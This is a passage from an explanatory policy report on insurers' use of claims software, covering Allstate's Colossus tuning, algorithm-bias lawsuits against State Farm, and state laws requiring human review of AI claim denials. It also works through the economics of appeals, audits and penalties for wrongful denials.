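When a driver injures someone, the driver's insurer may owe the victim medical bills, lost wages and general damages, which compensate for pain and other harm that comes without a bill. In the mid-1990s Allstate, a large car and home insurer, began using a program called Colossus to estimate general damages. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) includes a 2010 agreement between Allstate and state regulators that describes the method.

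An adjuster enters the medical details of the injury into Colossus. Using about 600 injury profiles and 10,000 rules, the program assigns severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands, and a curve converts the points into a dollar range. The adjuster also enters the bills, the lost wages and the victim's share of the blame, if any. An experienced colleague then sets the range within which the adjuster negotiates. Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car injury claims and settled more than 90% of those claims within the colleague's range.

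An insurer can lower payouts by adjusting the curve, without changing any medical rule. Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate "tuned" the curve to match recent settlements in each of 119 regions. The result depends on which settlements are included. For example, if 95 people with similar injuries settled for $10,000 and five settled for $40,000, the average is $11,500. If managers leave out the five as unusual, the average drops to $10,000, and the next 100 victims get lower offers.

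Tuning can also push payments down in steps. Under the rules Allstate accepted in 2010, it divides the total it paid by the total Colossus recommended, and generally adjusts the curve if the result falls outside 0.98 to 1.02. If adjusters settled for 5% less than the program recommended, Allstate would lower the curve by 5%. If they kept settling for 5% less than each new figure, a $10,000 recommendation would fall to about $7,740 after five rounds. If adjusters consistently paid more than the program recommended, the same process would raise the curve.

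Whether Allstate tuned Colossus to underpay is disputed. Allstate began redesigning its claims handling after it noticed that its injury payments were rising faster than both inflation and the industry's payments. The Consumer Federation of America says that the supplier marketed Colossus by promising significant savings on claims. A former Allstate manager alleged that staff removed outliers subjectively and that adjusters picked injury codes that produced lower values (Chicago Tribune's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*).

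### The 2010 settlement

After an 18-month examination, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, according to Insurance Journal (2010). The money was for training regulators to examine claims software, and none of it was for claimants. The payment equaled about $5 for each of the nearly two million claims in the data Allstate provided. The company admitted no wrongdoing.

Steve Nachman, a New York regulator, said the examiners had found irregularities in how Allstate used the program but no "systemic or institutional underpayment of claims" (PropertyCasualty360 (2010)). CLM reports that he also thought regional managers had too much discretion over tuning it. The examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on the case and read over a million pages, but decided not to review individual claim files. They therefore made no finding on whether any particular victim had received a fair amount.

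If an insurer tunes its software to its own settlements, its payments will match the software's recommendations even when both are too low. To detect this, independent adjusters would have to value a random sample of the injuries from scratch, much as the inspector general's doctors reviewed Medicare Advantage denials.

The agreement did address how Colossus's tuning could drift. Allstate had to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, follow written rules for excluding settlements and review at least 10% of the exclusions. It also could not reward adjusters for settling above or below the recommended value, which removed one reason to settle a little low each time.

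### Automated decisions on property claims

Property insurers face similar complaints about newer software. Two Black homeowners sued State Farm, alleging that its algorithms for screening claims were racially biased and delayed Black customers' claims. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall let much of the case, Huskey v. State Farm, go ahead. She found that the homeowners had plausibly linked the company's policy to racial disparities in its claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). She dismissed some claims under the Fair Housing Act because the homeowners had not shown how the alleged discrimination damaged their property.

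At that stage the case was still a proposed class action, and the court did not test the statistics in its ruling. To test them, experts would need to compare claims for similar damage under similar policies and check whether the screening software causes the difference in waiting times. As with prior authorization, delay can make the harm worse, because a leaking roof can ruin the rooms below while the insurer asks for more paperwork.

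A Florida bill sponsored by Representative Hillary Cassel, a lawyer who represents policyholders, would have required a qualified person to make every decision to deny or reduce a claim. Insurers could have used AI to help process claims but not as the only basis for such a decision (The Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 527*). An early version also required insurers to name the person responsible (Insurance Journal, 2025).

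Insurers objected that the bill could slow claims and that existing law already required fair handling, while hospitals' and doctors' groups supported it (WUSF, *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal*, 2025). The bill passed the House on March 5, 2026 and died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

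The bill usefully covered reduced payments, because property insurers can underpay a claim without denying it. But the bill would have changed little about a tool like Colossus, which recommends a figure to an adjuster, who makes the decision. Similarly, Cigna's doctors signed the denials that its software had prepared. Naming the decision-maker might have made that person more careful, unless the insurer still allowed only seconds per claim.

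### Suing over an underpayment

Injury and homeowners claims differ most from health insurance claims in what the claimant can win. Most workers with employer health plans can recover only the benefit the plan should have paid. A person injured in a car crash can sue the driver, and a jury may award more than the insurer offered. Homeowners can sue their own insurer and, in many states, seek extra damages if it acted in bad faith.

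Suppose an insurer underpays injury claims by $2,000 each, and each lawsuit costs it $10,000 to defend and ends with it paying the victim the missing $2,000. Underpaying stops being profitable once about 17% of victims sue. In the earlier health insurance example, refusing a $1,000 service stayed profitable until about 91% of patients appealed.

The threat of legal action is much weaker for small sums. If the underpayment is $200, a lawyer who takes a third of the award earns about $67, so hardly anyone will find a lawyer to take the case. As with lowered billing codes for doctors' visits, small, frequent errors are the safest for the payer.

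Suing as a group avoids this problem, but courts disagree about when to allow it. In July 2025 a federal judge in California certified a class of nearly 200,000 homeowners who say State Farm systematically underpaid their claims, in a dispute over how the company valued their belongings (Patti (2025), *Calif. Homeowners Win Cert. In State Farm Underpayment Suit*). In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit decertified a class of about 90,000 Tennessee drivers whose cars State Farm had written off. The judges held, 10 to 7, that State Farm had a right to show that it had paid individual owners a fair price (Bloomberg Law (2026), *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action*).

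The drivers objected to a "typical negotiation adjustment", which lowers a car's estimated value on the assumption that buyers bargain. Six federal appeals courts have now blocked class actions in disputes of this type, according to Bongat (2026) in *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action over total-loss car valuations*. If the adjustment wrongly took $500 from each car, State Farm would have kept $45 million, but each owner would have to decide whether to sue individually over $500.

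People on state home-care programmes, by contrast, generally cannot recover lost benefits from a state, as TechTonic Justice points out, so the $460,000 settlement in Arkansas was unusual. But the Idaho participants sued together and won a court order to improve and test the tool for everyone. Due process binds only governments, so Allstate's and State Farm's customers cannot use it to make an insurer test or explain its software.

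## Rules and remedies that change the cost of a wrong denial

In the earlier example, a health plan gained $910 by wrongly refusing a $1,000 service. A remedy can shrink that gain by cutting the share of the saving the plan keeps (s), getting more patients to appeal (a), making more appeals succeed (r), or adding to the other costs of being wrong (D). Most of the laws that states have passed since 2024 regulate who makes the decision, which changes none of these factors directly.

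### Laws that require a person to decide

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state inspectors may examine it. It is unclear whether a tool that approves some requests immediately and queues the rest for staff "delays" those requests. Guidance from the California Department of Insurance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats the ban without explaining it.

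The act's central requirement was not new, since California already allowed only licensed professionals to refuse care on medical grounds. Yet Ziegler describes a lawsuit there over PxDx in which Cigna members allege they never got the individual review they were owed. The act also sets no minimum review time, so a doctor can still sign a refusal within seconds. At $200 an hour, a required 15 minutes would cost the plan $50 and cut its gain on the $1,000 service only from $910 to $860. A minimum would matter more for cheap care, because an insurer that spends $50 to refuse a $40 blood test loses money.

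A minimum review time would cost little overall. If doctors had spent 15 minutes on each of the 4.1 million requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied in 2024, it would have cost about $205 million, or roughly $6 per member. The benefit to patients would depend on how willing reviewers are to disagree with the software, and the hospital experiments described earlier offer mixed evidence on that.

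California's regulator may fine a plan for each violation but does not have to, and the money goes to a state fund, not to the patient. A $25,000 fine for one in every 1,000 wrongful denials would add $25 to D. To cancel the $910 gain, the regulator would have to fine about one in 27. Large insurers can easily absorb state fines, according to Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*. Plans must also give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial, which may do more good than fines because it makes the denial easier to dispute.

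Four more states passed laws against AI denials in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). One of them, Arizona, requires a health care provider to review each claim or request independently before the insurer denies it. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes six laws from 2026.

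| State | Enacted | What the law requires | Likely effect on the gain from a wrongful denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | March 4 | A professional must read the medical record before an insurer lowers a billed code on AI's advice | Makes small reductions dearer |
| Utah | March 19 | Insurers must tell the state, doctors and members whether AI reviews requests | May raise a slightly |
| Washington | March 26 | No denial on AI's word alone; insurers report how many requests they denied with its help | Adds to D if the regulator acts on the reports |
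| Alabama | April 17 | Insurers certify yearly that their AI does not discriminate and that they check its accuracy | Adds to D if false certificates bring penalties |
| Maryland | April 28 | Quarterly reports of denials by type of service, and whether software was involved | Adds to D, because the regulator can investigate sharp rises |
| Georgia | May 5 | A licensed provider must review and approve any denial AI produces | Little |

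Indiana's law addresses the automatic downcoding described earlier but may not stop much of it, because a five-minute review of the record by a professional paid $50 an hour costs about $4, while lowering a visit by one level saves $40. The law also bars doctors from submitting claims that AI prepared unless a person has checked them.

Maryland's reports could be the most useful because they would show whether denials of a particular service jumped after an insurer bought a new tool, though not whether those denials were wrong.

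Most of these laws don't cover two large groups of denials. KFF notes that almost all of them apply only to decisions about medical necessity, which made up 5% of the reasons marketplace insurers gave for refusing claims in 2024. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, also generally exempts private employers' self-funded plans from state insurance rules. States can still regulate the insurer when an employer buys a policy, so Stateline's figure of 156 million people beyond the states' reach is too high, because it counts everyone with coverage through an employer.

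Employers can set their own terms. Golvala (2026) reports in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* that Connecticut announced rules for AI in the plans that cover its state employees. A private employer could write similar conditions into its contract with an administrator, and it can threaten more than a fine because it can take its business elsewhere.

Federal rules already require a clinician to review every medical denial by a Medicare Advantage plan. CMS also proposed rules on bias in plans' AI, but the Trump administration did not adopt them. Ziegler argues that CMS relies too much on procedure before the decision and too little on enforcement afterwards. She wants plans to disclose more, write more specific denial letters and help patients appeal. If such help tripled the appeal rate to 30% and the same share of appeals succeeded, the plan's gain would fall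 from $910 to $730.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Republicans in Congress tried and failed in 2025 to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. An executive order that December set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace "cumbersome" ones with national standards. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. If so, the state rules remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

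The White House proposal would let states keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws. KFF says it is unclear whether state rules on AI in coverage decisions would survive. States can lower the risk of federal law overriding their rules by writing them to apply to every denial, whether or not the insurer used AI. California's older rule that only a licensed professional may deny care does not mention AI, so a federal law about AI would presumably not affect it.

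If Congress did override the states' AI-specific rules, people who buy their own insurance or whose employers buy it for them would lose the most protection. Medicare Advantage members would still be covered by the federal rule. Members of self-funded plans would lose nothing, because the state rules don't cover them. ERISA entitles them only to a "full and fair" review, and federal regulators have not yet said how that standard applies to AI.

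### Software that may only approve

Several state laws effectively require the design insurers say they already use, in which software approves requests and people make the refusals. To see which errors remain, suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are valid, and reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the valid requests they read and wrongly approve 20% of the invalid ones. If they read every request, they wrongly refuse 45 and wrongly approve 20.

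Now suppose software approves 700 requests, 14 of them invalid, and sends the other 300 to the same reviewers. Of those 300, 214 are valid. The reviewers wrongly deny about 11 of these and wrongly approve 17 of the 86 invalid requests. Patients do much better than before, and wrongful approvals total 31, including the software's 14.

That result depends on the reviewers treating the 300 files as they would any others. They know the software did not approve these files, and may be more suspicious of them. If they wrongly refuse 21% of the valid requests among them instead of 5%, the benefit disappears. The result also depends on the plan having reviewed all 1,000 requests before it had the software. If the software's low cost led the plan to start reviewing them, the 11 wrongful denials would not have happened without it.

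The extra wrongful approvals also cost somebody money. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which six employers with self-funded plans accuse UnitedHealth of improperly approving claims and charging undisclosed fees. The approvals may have had nothing to do with AI. But if employers win cases like this and members rarely win theirs, an administrator has reason to set its software to refer more requests to reviewers.

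### Published denial rates

The federal rule that made insurers post their 2025 prior authorization figures by March 31, 2026 was meant to help people choose a plan. Publishing the figures adds to D if members leave over them. Suppose a plan earns $1,000 a year on each member and gains $910 from each of 1,000 wrong denials. It would have to lose 910 members to cancel the gain.

Few shoppers will get that far, because CMS offered a template for the figures but did not require it, and most insurers used their own formats. Some marketplace insurers posted one national average instead of a figure for each state, and KFF could not find CVS's marketplace figures at all. The figures also exclude prescription drugs and private employers' self-funded plans.

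The required percentages can also reward the wrong behaviour. A plan that receives 100,000 requests and refuses 10,000 has a denial rate of 10%. If it starts requiring approval for another 100,000 routine services and approves them all, the rate falls to 5%, but nobody gets more care and doctors fill in twice as many forms. The published overturn rate creates a worse incentive, because a high rate looks like an admission of error and a plan can lower it by rejecting more appeals.

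A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would require reporting of the numbers behind the percentages, including how many requests stayed refused after appeal. It would extend the reporting to drugs but still would not break the figures down by service. The administration says it will require more detailed reporting from Medicare Advantage plans starting in the 2027 plan year.

In 2025 Massachusetts made insurers submit their data by type of service. It then banned prior authorization for many kinds of in-network care, including physical therapy and scans for cancer patients. The data had shown that insurers nearly always approved some of this care. The ban prevents wrongful denials of prior authorization for these services, but insurers can still refuse the claims.

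### The insurers' pledge

The insurers that signed the June 2025 pledge cover 257 million Americans, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Insurers’ prior authorization commitments, 1 year in*. They promised to require prior authorization for fewer services, to have medical professionals review clinical denials, and to answer at least 80% of electronic requests in real time by 2027. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reports that Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, said when he announced it, "The pledge is not a mandate."

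In April 2026 the insurers' trade groups announced that their members had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, a cut of 11%. The cut was more than 15% in Medicare Advantage, according to Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with the government's. If 6.5 million is 11%, the insurers started from about 59 million requests across all their business, but Medicare Advantage plans alone decided 52.8 million in 2024. A 15% cut to that number would be nearly eight million, more than the entire reported cut. The insurers' figures probably cover only some plans, or less than a year.

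Which requests the insurers exempted from approval matters more than how many, and the trade group AHIP gave no details. Suppose a plan denies 8% of all requests and stops requiring approval for the most routine 11%, of which it had denied only 1%. Its total denials would fall by about 1.4%.

When KFF Health News asked more than a dozen of the signatories in February 2026 what they had changed, half gave no specifics. Eight signatories did not sign a follow-up commitment on electronic standards that April, though one of them, EmblemHealth, said in June that it would. Oz had spoken of public dashboards to track progress, but a year later KFF Health News found none.

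The pledge also leaves insurers free to refuse payment after approving care. Jocelyn Austin of Amherst, New York, spent weeks in a treatment centre for addiction to prescribed pills after her insurer, Independent Health, approved the admission. The centre later billed her more than $12,000 that the insurer had not paid. Independent Health says the services did not match what it had authorised and that an outside consultant agreed. Insurers that make fewer checks before treatment can make more afterwards, when a refusal leaves the patient with a bill rather than a delay.

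An insurer that breaks the pledge faces only some embarrassment, so the pledge adds little to the cost of a wrong denial. In July 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require Medicare Advantage plans to list every service that needs approval and report their denials.

### Lawsuits over automated denials

Members are suing UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over automated or algorithm-guided denials. All three cases were still ongoing in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter by a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry.

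The UnitedHealth case has gone furthest in discovery of the company's records. The remaining claims depend on the wording of members' plan documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A judge refused UnitedHealth's request to look first at only the named plaintiffs' cases, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a broad set of documents on its AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

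Besides the cost of the care they were refused, the plaintiffs seek a "price premium", the amount they say members overpaid for insurance that did not work as promised, according to their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*. That could be a much larger sum, because members could claim it even if UnitedHealth had never refused them care. UnitedHealth invokes the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. On September 1 the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its defenses and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the members could sue as a class.

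In the Humana case, a federal judge in Kentucky let members pursue claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of contract over the company's failure to tell them it used AI (Bloomberg Law, *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead*, 2025). Their request to sue as a class was due in June 2026, but in May they told the court they needed more time (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

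An insurer could weaken claims that rest on a plan's wording by promising less in the plan. Medicare Advantage plans would still have to follow the federal rule on clinicians, but CMS enforces that rule, and patients would no longer have the promise they sued on.

The Cigna case concerns employer plans, where ERISA limits what members can win. Members can sue for the benefit the plan owed, and a court may add their legal fees, but they generally cannot recover compensation for injury or punitive damages. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), a man whose plan would not pay for the arthritis drug his doctor prescribed took a different one and said it put him in hospital. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that ERISA blocked his claim for damages under Texas law.

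By itself, a remedy of this kind cannot make a wrongful denial unprofitable. If a group lawsuit had an even chance of forcing the plan in the $1,000 example to pay every patient who had not already won an appeal, the plan's average gain per denial would fall from $910 to $450. Even if the plan were certain to lose the suit, its only losses would be the $10 per denial it spent handling appeals and its legal fees, and it would have had the use of the money for years. To wipe out the gain, a court would have to award about twice the benefit at even odds, and about 20 times the benefit if only one wrongful denial in 20 led to a successful claim.

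Patients denied prior authorization can be in an even worse position. A patient who paid for the treatment anyway can seek to recover the bill, but one who went without it and has since died or no longer needs it may have nothing to claim.

### Appeals written by AI

Patients can now use AI tools, some of them free, to write appeals from their medical records, plan documents and clinical guidelines. KFF describes these tools but doesn't report how often the appeals succeed. The closest measurement is Awan and Raza's test of letters for doctors, which scored well, but no insurer received them. A success rate reported by a tool's supplier would have the same flaw as any overturn rate. A proper test would offer the tool to a random half of a group of patients with denials and compare how many in each half got their care covered.

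The tools should raise the appeal rate because they make appealing easier. An hourly worker who would not miss a shift over a small bill may well spend an hour contesting it. As people appeal weaker cases, the success rate should fall. If the appeal rate rises from 10% to 40% and the overturn rate falls from 80% to 60%, the plan's gain on a wrongly refused $1,000 service drops from $910 to $720.

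The effect could be larger on small claims, at least for a while. If an appeal costs the plan $100 to handle, wrongly refusing a $50 test goes from gaining the plan $36 to losing it $2. But insurers can automate their handling of appeals too. If that cuts the cost to $10 per appeal, the plan gains $34 from the wrong refusal.

Patients also risk their privacy, since the federal health privacy law does not cover most of the technology companies that build such tools. In a KFF poll, 77% of the public worried about the privacy of health information given to AI.

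### Changing what payers earn from a refusal

A reviewing company paid a flat fee per request gets no share of the savings from refusals. Suppose a company in Medicare's WISeR pilot handles 1,000 requests for a $1,000 procedure and earns $225 for each of 200 refusals. Medicare could instead pay it the same $45,000 as $45 per request, whatever the decision. The company would then have no reason to refuse a valid request, but it would want to handle each one as cheaply as possible. Since a refusal needs a clinician and an approval does not, it would probably approve too many requests.

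Flat fees also don't change the incentive of a payer that keeps the savings from denials. A Medicare Advantage plan can pay its reviewers a flat fee and still choose the reviewing company that denies most often. The more direct remedy is to charge the plan for each wrongful denial, based on an audit of denials whether or not patients appeal them.

Suppose a plan issues 10,000 denials in a year. Independent doctors review a random 300 and find that 40, or 13.3%, were wrongful, which implies about 1,330 wrongful denials across the plan. At an hour of a doctor's time per file, the audit costs about $60,000. The regulator then charges the plan a fixed penalty for each of the estimated 1,330. With a sample of 300, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 9.5% to 17%, so a cautious regulator would charge for the lower rate and raise the penalty per denial to make up the difference.

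The charge for wrongful denials has to depend on their number, not their share of all denials. Otherwise a plan that had issued 10,000 denials could halve its error rate by correctly denying another 10,000 duplicate bills.

How large should the penalty be? A plan rarely knows for certain that a request is valid. Call the probability q and the penalty P. In the running example the plan gains $910 from a wrongful denial and $980 from a correct one, so refusing pays on average when

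q × (910 − P) + (1 − q) × 980 > 0, or q < 980 ÷ (70 + P).

| Penalty per wrongful denial | A plan that considers only money refuses when |
|---|---|
| None | always |
| $1,000 | the request is less than 92% likely to be valid |
| $1,890 | the request is less than 50% likely to be valid |
| $5,000 | the request is less than 19% likely to be valid |

A penalty equal to the price of the service would lead the plan to approve only the requests that most clearly meet the rules. At nearly twice the price, it would approve requests that probably meet the rules and refuse the rest. A much higher penalty would lead it to approve many requests it had good reason to doubt.

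The scheme needs auditors who can tell a valid request from an invalid one, which is hardest when there is no agreement on what is medically necessary. A regulator could exclude files on which its own doctors disagree, but that would leave those patients unprotected.

Exempting reliable doctors from review, often called gold carding, prevents wrongful denials because the insurer no longer rules on their requests. Some insurers do this for doctors with an approval rate of around 90% or more. Suppose such a doctor sends 100 requests a year for $1,000 services, and five are invalid. If reviewers would have caught all five, the exemption costs the plan $5,000 in care. If each review costs $50, the plan saves $5,000 on reviews and breaks even. If each costs $1, it saves only $100. Cheap automated review therefore weakens an insurer's reason to offer exemptions, even though the doctor's paperwork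 may cost as much as before.

Gold carding also makes published denial rates harder to interpret. Once the most careful doctors no longer send requests, a larger share of the remaining requests is invalid, and the insurer's denial rate rises.

### The cost of stricter rules

Insurers object that limits on review will raise premiums and bring back wasteful care. AHIP calls prior authorization "a vital patient safeguard", and in an Aetna survey, 65% of providers agreed it has a legitimate role. Oz, who pressed insurers to cut back on it, also defends it for some procedures, such as knee arthroscopy.

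Paying for the care that plans wrongly refuse would be fairly cheap. By the earlier estimate, Medicare Advantage plans wrongly denied 600,000 to 800,000 prior authorization requests in 2024. Covering them would cost about $17 to $22 per member per year at $1,000 per request. At $3,000 per request, it would cost $50 to $67, well under 1% of what Medicare pays a plan for a typical member.

The objection is stronger against remedies that make plans review less. In Medicare's drug plans, prior authorization saved far more than its paperwork cost, probably in part because doctors sent fewer requests. A state that bans review of a service prevents wrongful denials but also loses this kind of saving. The loss may be small where insurers approve nearly every request, as with some of the services Massachusetts exempted, unless the requirement had been discouraging doctors from making requests.

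A heavy penalty for wrong denials could have a similar effect by making plans approve doubtful requests. Regulators could limit this by also auditing a sample of approvals and charging plans for wrongful ones when they are spending somebody else's money. A plan that bears its own risk already pays for its wrongful approvals.

Several of the new state laws do not take effect until 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on premiums. Rules that only require a clinician's signature are unlikely to prevent many wrongful denials, so they are also unlikely to raise premiums much.
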